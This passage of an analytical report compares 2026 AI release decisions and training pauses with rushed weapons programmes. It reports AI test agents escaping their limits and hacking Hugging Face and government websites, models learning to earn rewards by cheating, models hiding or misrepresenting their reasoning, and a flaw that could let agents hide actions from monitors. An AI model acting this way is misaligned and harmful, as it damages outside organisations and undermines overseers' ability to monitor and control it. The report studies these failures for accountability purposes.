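| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests |
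| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The restart in early July was probably the most important mistake. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. They repaired the service without understanding that agents were getting around the limits of the test, so the agents soon found new ways to do it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone there hid the warnings, whereas Phoenix's executives kept bad news from their deputy minister. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

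OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

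The investigators had unusually good access, including the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 7 to 13 July. The agents did most of their damage that week, but staff had missed the main warnings before it began. Outsiders therefore learned a lot about the models, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI and the press to learn what the company's staff knew and decided.

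Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### The employees who warned about monitoring

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw messages about the warnings, reported this on 29 September, and The Straits Times republished the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

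This is more direct evidence of schedule pressure than the Boeing case, because executives reportedly cited the release date when employees raised the weakness that later let the attack go unnoticed.

The link to the attack is less certain. OpenAI did not plan to release the model that led the attack, so that model had no launch date to meet. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. The company uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a rule that slowed the tests could have delayed a product. The employees also warned about poor monitoring in general, and the executives may not have known that agents were already escaping their limits.

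In its August summary, OpenAI wrote that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It blamed weaknesses in how it had handled and passed on warnings, and did not mention a deadline. Those weaknesses and deadline pressure could both have contributed, since people in a hurry are less likely to ask what another team has seen.

### Restraint at Anthropic before the summer

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence of restraint before any known harm. In early April the company said it would not release the model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. It gave access only to selected organisations. By August it was offering ordinary customers models with cyber safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, while some partners used a related model, Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards.

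A model can harm the public even if the public cannot use it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The restricted release kept the unprotected model away from ordinary customers, but the people testing it also needed safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also made some less visible sacrifices. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it paused all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which it trains models, for about a month.

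Before the April freeze, Anthropic had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake on 27 June.

To see what such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its simulated limits and attack simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The faults were far more concentrated than in a normal training run, but the experiment suggests that an unchecked training task can cause trouble long after training ends.

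Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two months on this, it took about 25 engineer-years. Anthropic had its own reasons to do this much work, because Mythos was valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to try to steal.

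Despite this work, Anthropic had not properly secured its cybersecurity evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It mostly checked a sample of records after the tests finished. The three incidents it disclosed on 30 July took place in an outside organisation's test environment that someone had accidentally left connected to the internet. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misbehaviour.

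### The pauses after July

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, after its new security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

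OpenAI said this work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. During the pause, researchers continued with smaller training runs and tests, and staff could still use models in ways that met the new rules.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It told Axios it needed time to add real-time monitoring and make its isolated environments harder to escape (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

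In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long a pause lasts. Conditions for restarting are more useful than a fixed period. OpenAI had requirements to meet, which the F-35B did not have during its probation, but OpenAI wrote them itself and decided when it had met them.

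### Releasing a model rated Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI raised the possibility that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools at that point, and also required Astra to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before wider internal use. The evaluation requirement directly reduces concurrency, because the model has to pass a test before more of the company relies on it.

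OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after raising the concern. It first offered the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to offer them next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to people doing defensive work. Other customers got a version that refuses many cybersecurity requests, including some legitimate ones.

The company published some of the evidence behind its decision in September. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but even 100 tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. OpenAI also designed the test around a known incident, so it may reveal little about new kinds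 of misbehaviour.

Another set of tests used requests written to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate software to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI delayed Astra because of a test result, not because the model had harmed anyone, and Astra played no part in the July attack. But OpenAI raised the concern only 18 days after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while regulators and the press were watching. This case therefore does not show whether the same test result would have delayed the model in an ordinary month.

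### Eleven days without frontier training

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it contained the incident, then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause was shorter than the one in August but probably disrupted more work per day, because staff also lost models they used in their own work.

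During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

This gave OpenAI a much better basis for restarting than it had in early July, when it repaired one service without knowing the wider problem. But the company did not describe the work publicly until 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported several other weaknesses found in a trial review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times'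 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In late September it apologised for hacking Australian government websites in June, when its agents obtained non-public data and added files to a server, according to Mother Jones. The company had evidently not noticed or not understood many of these incidents when they happened, and its pauses responded only to the problems it knew about.

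### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits.

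This is the clearest case among OpenAI's actions in 2026 of a requirement working as it should. The model failed tests of its behaviour, and the company abandoned the public launch. Phoenix's executives went ahead with their launch despite similar evidence of failure.

The decision was easier than theirs in some ways. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers already had a recent model. OpenAI was also in the middle of its September pause, when another incident would have been especially damaging. None of this makes the decision wrong, but the company might choose differently if a rival were ahead and it had no other new model to sell.

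Independent academics welcomed the decision, with reservations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

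### What the restraint cost

The table compares the main actions. The costs are rough judgments, since neither company has published figures.

| Action | Duration | Timing | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards some Mythos Preview training | 3 days of training | Before known harm | Small |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public | From April | Before known harm | Potentially large, in lost sales |
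| Anthropic freezes training environments and reassigns engineers | About a month for the freeze, longer for many engineers | Before known harm | Substantial staff time and delayed features |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | After the Hugging Face attack | Large research delays |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Several weeks | After its models accessed real systems | Moderate, since other training continued |
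| OpenAI restricts and delays Astra | Under 4 weeks before release | Before known harm from Astra, but after the attack | Moderate, with continuing limits on cybersecurity customers |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training and internal use | 11 days | After another escape | Large for each day of the pause |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Before public release | Moderate, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale |

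OpenAI's two training pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when it discovered what its agents had done, and 1 October. Each pause covered only part of its work, but losing up to a third of that time for some of its most important training is a real sacrifice for a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

Yet every broad pause in training followed an incident. Before July, Anthropic restricted a release, repaired its training environments and moved staff to security, but neither company is known to have stopped most of its frontier training because of a test result alone. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, since a pause that prevents an incident is less likely to be reported. Both companies also had reasons to hold back that had little to do with public safety. After the attack, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and Florida's attorney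 general asked a court to stop the company from developing new products without independently approved safety standards.

### Models that may never be released

By November the debate inside the companies had moved from whether to delay releases to whether to release some models at all. Mills reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option was to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell products made with their help.

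Worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the sources may not represent most staff. But their main technical concern, that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false explanations of it, is plausible. If this becomes common, the monitoring that both companies strengthened after July will be less reliable, because much of it depends on reading what a model writes as it works.

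Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but does not prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. A former OpenAI safety employee has called for AI companies to bring in safety experts from aviation and nuclear engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Such experts also need the authority to stop a project, as the 737 MAX showed.

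Outsiders can also see less of internal use than of a public release. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but they file these reports privately. Transformer cites a legal commentator who thinks OpenAI might not have been required to report the Hugging Face attack as an incident. From January 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are adequate.

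The safety review that OpenAI now requires before internal use goes further than these laws. It might have caught the mathematics model before staff relied on it, but it probably would not have prevented the July attack, because those agents were still being tested. During testing, the public depends on OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, and on someone stopping the test when an alert arrives.

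## Why early fielding can pay and what it costs on average

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up research time and sales when they held models back in 2026. Delay has drawbacks in every programme, so the right amount of testing is rarely the maximum possible. A simple model can show when it makes sense to stop testing early, and how rivals or harm that falls on outsiders can lead developers to stop too soon. Across past weapons programmes, concurrency (starting production before development is finished) has only a weak statistical link to rising costs, although some very expensive failures involved it.

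### When to stop testing

Suppose that each week of delay costs a developer c, for example in lost sales. An untested system has a probability p of failing seriously, and a failure would do harm H. Testing finds the easy faults first and makes slower progress later, so after t weeks the probability of failure has fallen to p·e^(−kt). The constant k describes how quickly testing removes risk. The total expected cost is then

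C(t) = c·t + p·H·e^(−kt)

Another week of testing costs c and prevents roughly k·p·H·e^(−kt) of expected harm. The developer should continue as long as a week of testing prevents more harm than it costs, and stop when the two amounts are equal. This happens at

t* = (1/k) · ln(k·p·H/c)

If k·p·H is less than c, even the first week of testing is not worth its cost, and the developer should release the system immediately.

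The numbers in the table are illustrative. In the first row, k is 0.1, so testing removes almost 10% of the remaining risk each week. The other values are p = 0.5, H = $1,000 million and c = $10 million.

| Case | Best stopping time for the developer | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 16 weeks | 10% |
| Delay costs three times as much | 5 weeks | 30% |
| Outsiders bear two thirds of the harm | 5 weeks | 30% |
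| Testing removes risk twice as fast | 12 weeks | 5% |
| A repair after release prevents half the harm | 9 weeks | 20% |

Tripling the cost of delay shortens testing as much as shifting two thirds of the harm to outsiders, because the stopping time depends on the ratio of H to c. Five weeks of testing is best for society if delay costs it $30 million a week, perhaps because patients are waiting for a treatment. But if outsiders bear two thirds of the harm, stopping after 5 weeks instead of 16 saves the developer about $43 million while raising the total expected cost from $261 million to $351 million. Making the developer pay for all the harm would remove this incentive, provided it could afford to pay.

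The fourth case supports OpenAI's argument that automation can shorten testing safely, because both the time and the risk fall. An outsider who sees only that testing is shorter cannot tell whether the tests have improved or the developer is in more of a hurry.

The model assumes that the developer knows how likely a failure is. With the starting values, a developer who wrongly believed that the probability of failure, p, was 0.1 instead of 0.5 would release the system without testing it, despite its even chance of failing. Such mistakes are easy to make. *Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009) cites a 1998 survey of 300 risk analysts in the US defence department and industry, which indicated that 44% of the ranges in their risk estimates were intuitive judgments and that managers ignored 18% of unfavourable assessments.

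The formula also treats testing as steady progress towards a release, but an early test can show that the whole design is wrong, as with the Redesigned Kill Vehicle. This makes the first tests more valuable than the formula implies, especially before a programme spends heavily on production.

### Fixing faults after release

Because developers can often repair software after release, releasing a system with more faults can be better overall. In the last row of the table, a repair prevents half the harm from a failure. The best stopping time falls from 16 weeks to 9 and failures become twice as likely, but the total expected cost drops from $261 million to about $192 million.

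*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers install it. The published version (2006) concludes that the company therefore has a reason to release a buggier program early and patch it later, when it has more customers.

In the model, a monopolist releases its program later than is best for society. The program has fewer bugs as a result, but customers wait too long for it. When two companies compete, the one that offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its program starts with more bugs, but Arora and colleagues find that customers still benefit because they can use it sooner and the company invests more in patches.

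This argument works well for releasing a word processor early, but it is much weaker when each repair is expensive or the first failure does most of the harm. The F-35 programme had to repair aircraft one at a time. Boeing could send new software to the whole 737 MAX fleet, but only after two crashes had shown the need for it.

### What a rival changes

A rival can raise a developer's cost of delay without making the system more useful to society. Suppose two developers both have the starting values in the table, and the first to release gains an extra $400 million. If each week of delay lowers a developer's chance of being first by 5 percentage points, the developer loses another $20 million a week on average. This triples its cost of delay, so it tests for 5 weeks instead of 16.

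Because both developers speed up equally, neither becomes more likely to win. But each now has a 30% chance of failure and is about $90 million worse off than if both had waited. An agreement to test for 16 weeks would benefit both, though either could gain by breaking it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed a similar problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the teams' incentives to be safe. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. The danger is smaller if success depends mainly on skill, because a team then gains less by taking risks.

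Gan's own model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Faster research improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three have at stake. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its speed but bears only part of the danger it creates.

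In the main example, the companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts. The model offers a possible explanation if companies do race this fast, but it cannot show that they will.

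Companies race mostly because of the prize for being first. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each month. Without the prize, a company would accept a month's delay if it lowered this total by 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay lowers it by 0.083, about 11 times as much, so companies would slow down if they were not competing. Competition matters less when the danger is smaller. It explains 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule in the main example, but about 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Both percentages are averages over the two orders in which Gan can remove the competition and the shared danger, because the order affects the result.

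Several things could reverse the race or make slowing down pointless:

- A rule that binds every company removes the fear of falling behind. Restraint by one company achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.
- If every company immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real open releases come late and leave out some research.
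- Delay can increase the danger if most of it comes from simply having a powerful model in use and safety research makes little progress in the meantime.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed helps less. In Gan's main example, making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Gan criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September 2026, for committing them to safety controls and audits without limiting how fast they develop AI.

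Other recent models differ on whether openness between developers reduces risk-taking. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, two companies share the risk of a disaster. The companies race permanently if that risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from each other. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. More openness may therefore help or harm, depending on whether developers use the information to check an agreement or to judge how much risk they need to take to win.

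### Concurrency and cost across many programmes

These models show that early fielding can be sensible or harmful, but not which is more common. The best statistics come from US weapons programmes, where several researchers have compared concurrency with cost growth above the original estimate.

In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) studied 14 systems that the military services developed during the 1970s and later fielded. Glass measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing time that would come after the Pentagon approved production. The final cost per unit averaged 193% of the original estimate in the five programmes with the least concurrency and 288% in the four with the most.

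Individual programmes varied too much for the link between concurrency and cost growth to be conclusive. The Copperhead artillery shell had 67% of its testing after production approval, and its cost reached 527% of the estimate. The CH-47 helicopter had the same share of testing after approval but reached only 141%. Concurrency explained about 14% of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delays.

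The correlation in Glass's data is weak, but the effect could still be large. The best-fit line rises from 170% of the original estimate with no overlap to 315% with complete overlap. But with only 14 programmes, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.76. The data are therefore consistent with anything from slightly lower costs to a strong tendency for concurrency to raise costs.

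RAND used a larger database of about 120 mature programmes and measured how many months operational testing overlapped with early production. It found no strong pattern, though among programmes with some overlap, more overlap seemed to go with lower cost growth. RAND warned that some dates in its data did not match the actual test dates.

Birchler and colleagues, at the research organisation CNA, compared 28 programmes. They measured concurrency, the overlap between development and production, by the share of development money that Congress authorised in years when it also authorised production money. In the 2011 version of their study, published in Defense Acquisition University's *Defense AR Journal*, they tested whether a moderate amount of overlap might be best and found little sign that it was. Cost growth averaged about 110% in programmes that planned less than 30% overlap, compared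 with about 50% in the others.

| Study | Programmes | Measure of concurrency | Link with cost growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 14 | Share of initial operational testing time after production approval | Weak, with more overlap going with higher growth |
| RAND | Database of about 120 | Months of overlap between operational testing and early production | No strong pattern |
| Birchler and colleagues | 28 | Share of development money in years with production money | No reliable link, though low planned overlap did worse |

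The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had earlier reviewed 62 programmes from 1940 to 1977 and found no link between concurrency and whether they met their goals for cost, schedule or performance. Glass could not check this result because the board had not published its detailed data or definitions.

### Why GAO's cases look worse

These studies do not support a general rule that concurrency raises costs. GAO has drawn a much less favourable conclusion from individual cases, though the two findings could both be right. Its *Missile Defense Opportunity Exists to Strengthen Acquisitions by Reducing Concurrency* reports, for example, that three missile defence programmes suffered significant ill effects from concurrency in 2011 alone.

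Auditors tend to examine programmes that are in trouble, so the harm in their cases is probably greater than average. Concurrency is also common (Glass classified 13 of 31 major programmes as highly concurrent), so many failures would involve it even if it caused none of them.

The statistical studies have the opposite bias, because they leave out the worst failures. Glass included only systems that the services had put into use, and Birchler and colleagues also excluded programmes that never got that far. Neither sample would include a failure like the Division Air Defense gun. The Army bought 146 of the guns before testing was complete, and the programme ended in 1985 after tests cast doubt on whether they worked well enough. Birchler and colleagues acknowledge that their results would understate the risk of concurrency if it leads to cancellations.

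Programme managers also choose how much overlap to plan, and they may choose less when a system is difficult. This could explain why the CNA programmes with little planned overlap did badly. RAND found a similar pattern with prototypes, which should reveal problems before a programme commits to production. Costs grew by 26% on average in programmes that built prototypes and by 16% in programmes that did not. RAND suggested that the programmes with prototypes may have been more technically challenging, in which case the difference would not show that prototyping raises costs.

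Some costs of concurrency are also too small to detect in such varied data. In 2012 the F-35's known retrofits came to under 4% of what the affected aircraft had cost to build. With costs as variable as those in Glass's sample, researchers would need roughly 1,900 programmes in each of two groups to reliably detect even a 10-point difference in cost growth, far more major programmes than the Pentagon has run. The retrofits still matter, because a few percent of a large programme is a lot of money.

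The studies also compare programmes with their own plans rather than with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a sequential programme plans to take 10 years and runs 50% late, while a concurrent one plans to take 7 years and runs 70% late. The concurrent programme has the larger percentage overrun but delivers about three years sooner. To allow a better comparison, Glass suggested that the Pentagon prepare an alternative plan with minimal overlap for each of its most important concurrent programmes.

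GAO's main complaint in 1990 was that systems did not perform as intended. A study of costs can easily miss this, because a programme can stay within its budget by delivering a weapon that does less.

The harm from concurrency probably depends heavily on how well engineers understand the design when production starts. Birchler and colleagues similarly suggested that concurrency probably raises costs only under particular circumstances, which they could not identify. The CE-II interceptor and the F-35 both went into production with major faults that testing had not yet revealed. Averages that mix them with simpler or better understood systems are a poor guide to programmes like these.

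A change in Pentagon policy provides further, rather ambiguous evidence. The Pentagon encouraged concurrency in the 1960s, then switched to "fly before you buy" in 1969 and strengthened its oversight of programmes. McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, compared 156 completed programmes for the Institute for Defense Analyses. He found that average growth in unit cost, after allowing for budgets and other factors, was 54 to 84 percentage points lower in the periods after 1969 than in the late 1960s. This fits GAO's view, but several rules changed at once. Cost growth also did not return to its old level after 1977, when the Defense Science Board recommended more concurrency.

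### Why first estimates are too low

Concurrency may explain only a little of the growth in costs. McNicol argues that much of the rest comes from estimates that were unrealistic from the start.

Weapons programmes compete for money, most fiercely when budgets are tight. The table shows how much unit costs grew, on average, in programmes that began under different conditions.

| Period | Started when budgets were tight | Started when budgets were generous |
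|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| Fiscal years 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

A manager whose programme might lose its funding has a reason to make it look cheap. According to McNicol, the manager can assume that an aircraft will weigh less than it probably will, that the factory will build more units a year than future budgets are likely to cover, or that a new design method will save an unrealistic amount. Senior officials may accept such an estimate because the alternatives are to cancel programmes, delay them or ask for less capable weapons.

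The evidence for this explanation is moderate. After McNicol controlled for other factors, a generous initial budget was associated with cost growth about 23 points lower, and high priority with growth about 16 points lower. If there were no real effect, each result would have had a 7% probability of arising by chance. The model explained only a quarter of the variation, and it cannot show whether any particular manager deliberately chose a low figure.

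Contractors have similar incentives. GAO's 2026 assessment found that none of the critical technologies for a new short-range air defence missile was fully mature. The Army's review rated some of them as less mature than the contractors had reported. Programme officials were not sure why, but thought the contractors might be using a looser definition of maturity, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*.

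A low estimate is especially effective at winning approval when a programme is hard to stop later. Suppose a weapon is worth $8 billion to the government but will really cost $10 billion. Officials would reject it if they were given an honest estimate, so its supporters say it will cost $7 billion. By the time the true cost becomes clear, the programme has spent $6 billion. Finishing it will cost another $4 billion, which is less than the weapon is worth, so officials sensibly continue, even though the whole programme costs more than the weapon is worth.

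Glass notes that few programmes are cancelled once the Pentagon has approved even a low rate of production, so starting production early can secure a programme sooner. Glass also notes that contractors may support concurrency, the overlap of development and production, because it gets the government to commit production money sooner. Managers may also want to see the weapon delivered before they move to another job. Concurrency can also protect a programme from useful scrutiny, since a compressed schedule leaves fewer reviews at which someone could change its budget.

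Despite these motives, not every concurrent programme is a political manoeuvre. Budget cuts and repeated reviews can disrupt a good programme and raise its cost, and a firm commitment helps a factory keep its skilled workers. But outsiders should be more sceptical of claims of urgency from people who would also benefit from a commitment that is hard to reverse.

### Compressed testing in 2026

Several programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment had left little margin for problems in testing. In April the Air Force decided to begin producing the T-7 training jet, although most of its developmental testing will continue until April 2028 and tests of lower-priority requirements until May 2029. Breaking Defense reports that GAO attributes the delays largely to extra engineering analysis, slow software work, and shortages of maintenance staff and spare parts.

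The Air Force cut the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile's planned test flights from seven to five, and programme officials still told GAO that there was "effectively zero margin left" in the schedule. A significant failure would probably keep the programme from completing all five flights within its five-year limit. Even if each flight had only a 10% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one failure in five flights would be about 41%. The Air Force wants results from at least the first three flights before it decides whether to buy the missile in fiscal year 2027.

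Officials working on the next presidential aircraft, the VC-25B, also said compressed testing was their biggest risk. By October 2025 the Air Force had approved only 7 of about 80 certification plans. The aircraft programme has more time to respond than the missile programme because it has not yet set a date for operational testing. None of these programmes has failed because of its schedule, but all three have less time than they might need to correct a serious fault.

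### Early fielding that worked

Successes are less well known because auditors have less reason to write about them. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile in the 1960s more than two years before field testing began. According to Glass, the programme still met its most critical goals, including those for performance and deployment, without significant delays or cost increases. Other reviewers have cited the Polaris submarine, the Minuteman missile and the F-5E fighter as similar successes. People choose these examples because they turned out well, so the examples show that concurrency can work but not how often it does.

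During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States sent two aircraft equipped with JSTARS, a radar system for tracking vehicles on the ground, while the system was still in development. They helped commanders follow the movements of Iraqi forces. The unfinished radar was useful because commanders had other sources of information, and if it missed a vehicle, they would usually be no worse off than without it. A false report could still have misled them, so they needed to know that the system was unfinished.

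In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for COVID-19 vaccines, paid companies to manufacture vaccines while clinical trials were still running, so that doses would be ready if the trials succeeded. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money it had spent on those doses. But the public received no vaccine until trial results had shown that it worked.

Making vaccine doses before the trials finish can be a good bet. Suppose a batch costs $1 billion and the vaccine has an even chance of failing. Making the batch early wastes $500 million on average. If the vaccine works, people get it 12 weeks sooner, so early production pays if each of those weeks is worth more than about $83 million. In a pandemic that kills thousands of people a week, a week is worth far more. The same calculation would not justify giving people the vaccine before the trials finish, because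 a harmful vaccine could injure them, and discarding the remaining doses would not undo the injuries.

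## Where frontier AI developers resemble these programmes and where they differ

The statistics on concurrency come from weapons programmes, so they cannot show whether AI developers run the same risks. Comparing the cases directly is cruder, but it gives some idea of how similar they are. The first table covers the pressures in each case.

| Case | Who set the date | What overlapped | Which requirement moved |
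|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | The president | Design, testing and production of interceptors | The number of interceptors, and later some kill-vehicle requirements |
| F-35 | The Pentagon | Flight testing and production | Combat functions, then radars, on delivery |
| Phoenix | The department's executives | Unfinished testing and the loss of pay advisers | More than 100 pay functions |
| 737 MAX | Boeing, in competition with Airbus | A redesign of MCAS and certification | None formally, but Boeing did not redo its failure assessments |
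| Testing before AI releases | The developers | Outside testing and further training | None formally, but OpenAI had no test for its rule against flattery |
| AI safety frameworks | The developers | Rewriting the rules and building the models they cover | Anthropic's promise to pause, and OpenAI's tracking of persuasion |
| Internal use of AI models | The developers | Testing, internal use and work on the next model | OpenAI left its usual monitoring out of the July tests |

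The second table covers the checks.

| Case | Outside tester | Who bore the harm | Could a fix reach systems in use? | What slowed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | DOT&E | Taxpayers, and the public if an attack came | Yes, one interceptor at a time | Failed flight tests, and one official who cancelled a kill vehicle |
| F-35 | DOT&E | Taxpayers and the armed services | Yes, one aircraft at a time | Faults and rising costs, which slowed purchases |
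| Phoenix | None, though Gartner reviewed the plans | Government employees | Only slowly | Nothing before launch |
| 737 MAX | The FAA, which delegated much of the work | Passengers and crew | Yes, once the FAA approved new software | A second crash |
| Testing before AI releases | METR, UK AISI and others, by invitation | Users | Yes, in about a day for GPT-4o | OpenAI withdrew one update after release |
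| AI safety frameworks | None with a veto, though EU regulators can challenge thresholds | The public, if weaker rules let a dangerous model through | Yes, for models the developer still controls | The July attack, which led OpenAI to tighten its rules |
| Internal use of AI models | METR and Redwood, mostly afterwards | Hugging Face and other outside organisations | Yes for the model, but nobody could undo the break-ins | Incidents, and sometimes test results |

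In all seven cases, the people who set the date wanted the system in use. Among the outside testers, only the FAA could have kept a system out of service on its own authority, and it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

### Normalization of deviance

The most developed argument that AI developers share the weaknesses of older programmes starts with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. An O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in freezing weather, but managers overruled them.

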